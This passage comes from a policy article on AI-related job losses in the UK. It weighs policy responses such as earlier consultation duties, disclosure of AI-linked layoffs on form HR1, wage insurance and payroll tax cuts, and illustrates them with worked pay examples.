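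Fookes had asked how the department was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs in particular. Western mentioned the new institute in reply but not the unit, and named no statistic for either kind of job. The £23 million should pay for a lot of research. If the institute uses payroll records to follow hiring as well as redundancies, it could find the losses that HR1 forms miss.

None of the measures on Western's list replaces lost wages. If the 45-year-old claims handler finds a new job at £24,000, statutory redundancy pay covers the £6,000-a-year drop in income for about 14 months. After that, the worker bears the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the promise as Narayan worded it.

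The government may be preparing to do more. *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Koopman, 2026) reported at the end of September that the government was planning for job losses on a much larger scale.

### What else the government could do

Calls for stronger action predate the Deloitte survey. In March 2024 the think tank IPPR estimated that AI put up to eight million British jobs at risk. In *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, IPPR presented this as the worst in a range of scenarios and argued that government, employers and unions could steer towards a better one. The figure is more than 20 times the fall that the Bank of England's panel expected over three years, which would be about 340,000 private-sector jobs. More recently, Rougeot urged policymakers in *Will AI take everyone’s job?* to step in now to protect jobs.

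Under current law, an employer has to consult when it proposes redundancies, but by then it may already have signed a long contract for the software. Unions want employers to consult earlier. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress published a draft bill that would have made employers consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them. German employers already have to inform works councils about plans to use AI. Staff often know things that managers don't. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia might have avoided its embarrassing reversal over 45 jobs if it had first asked the people answering the phones whether calls were falling.

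The difficulty is deciding when the duty to consult begins. Suppliers add AI features to ordinary office software every few weeks, and a company buying a tool may not know which jobs will change. If employers had to consult on every update, consultation would soon become a formality. Limiting the duty to systems that the employer expects to replace a set number of working hours would be more practical, but it would give employers a reason to underestimate the hours.

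**Disclosure of AI-related cuts.** In 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed a bill requiring employers to say whether AI played a part in mass layoffs when they file the advance notice required by US federal law. The newsletter The AI/Labor Report said that the governor would sign the bill and that the rule would apply from 1 October 2026. Britain could do the same cheaply by adding a question to form HR1. Employers risk more by giving the government a false answer than by making a vague remark to investors, so the answers might be more reliable than company announcements.

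But employers would still have to judge what caused each cut, and the hotel that replaced a receptionist after its labour costs rose could honestly answer either way. The question would also miss jobs that disappear when people leave and aren't replaced. If companies thought a "yes" would bring bad publicity, some might freeze hiring instead of making redundancies, and the official count of AI job losses would fall while the real number stayed the same. Requiring large employers to report how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI would cover more of the losses, though the reports would be harder to check.

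**Wage insurance** would pay workers part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If it covered half the gap for two years, the claims handler who went from £30,000 to £24,000 would get £3,000 a year. This comes closest to what Narayan promised, because it compensates people for part of their actual loss. It also rewards them for taking a new job quickly. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and found that those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

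However, officials would struggle to prove that a particular person lost their job because of AI. They would have to either reject many deserving claims or cover everyone who loses a job, which would cost much more. Wage insurance also does not help graduates who have never had a job.

**Lower payroll taxes.** Employers' groups have opposed the 2025 rise in National Insurance since the government announced it. Reversing it would make people cheaper compared with software, and would also help with hiring, which the other proposals barely address. But it wouldn't make a human receptionist cheaper for the hotel that could buy an AI one for £25,500 a year. The human's cost would fall from £26,600 to about £25,800, because most of the increase came from the minimum wage. Abolishing the tax would lower that cost to £23,800, but in that example the software's price later fell to £23,000.

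A general cut would also be expensive, since the government expected the 2025 rise to bring in about £25 billion a year before employers adjusted pay and hiring. Most of the money would go to employers of people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten. It would be cheaper to extend the existing relief for most workers under 21 to everyone under 25. An employer would then save £3,750 a year on a graduate earning £30,000, about 11% of the cost of wages and tax. But it would save the same amount on graduates it would have hired anyway, and it might start to prefer 23-year-old applicants to equally good 26-year-olds.
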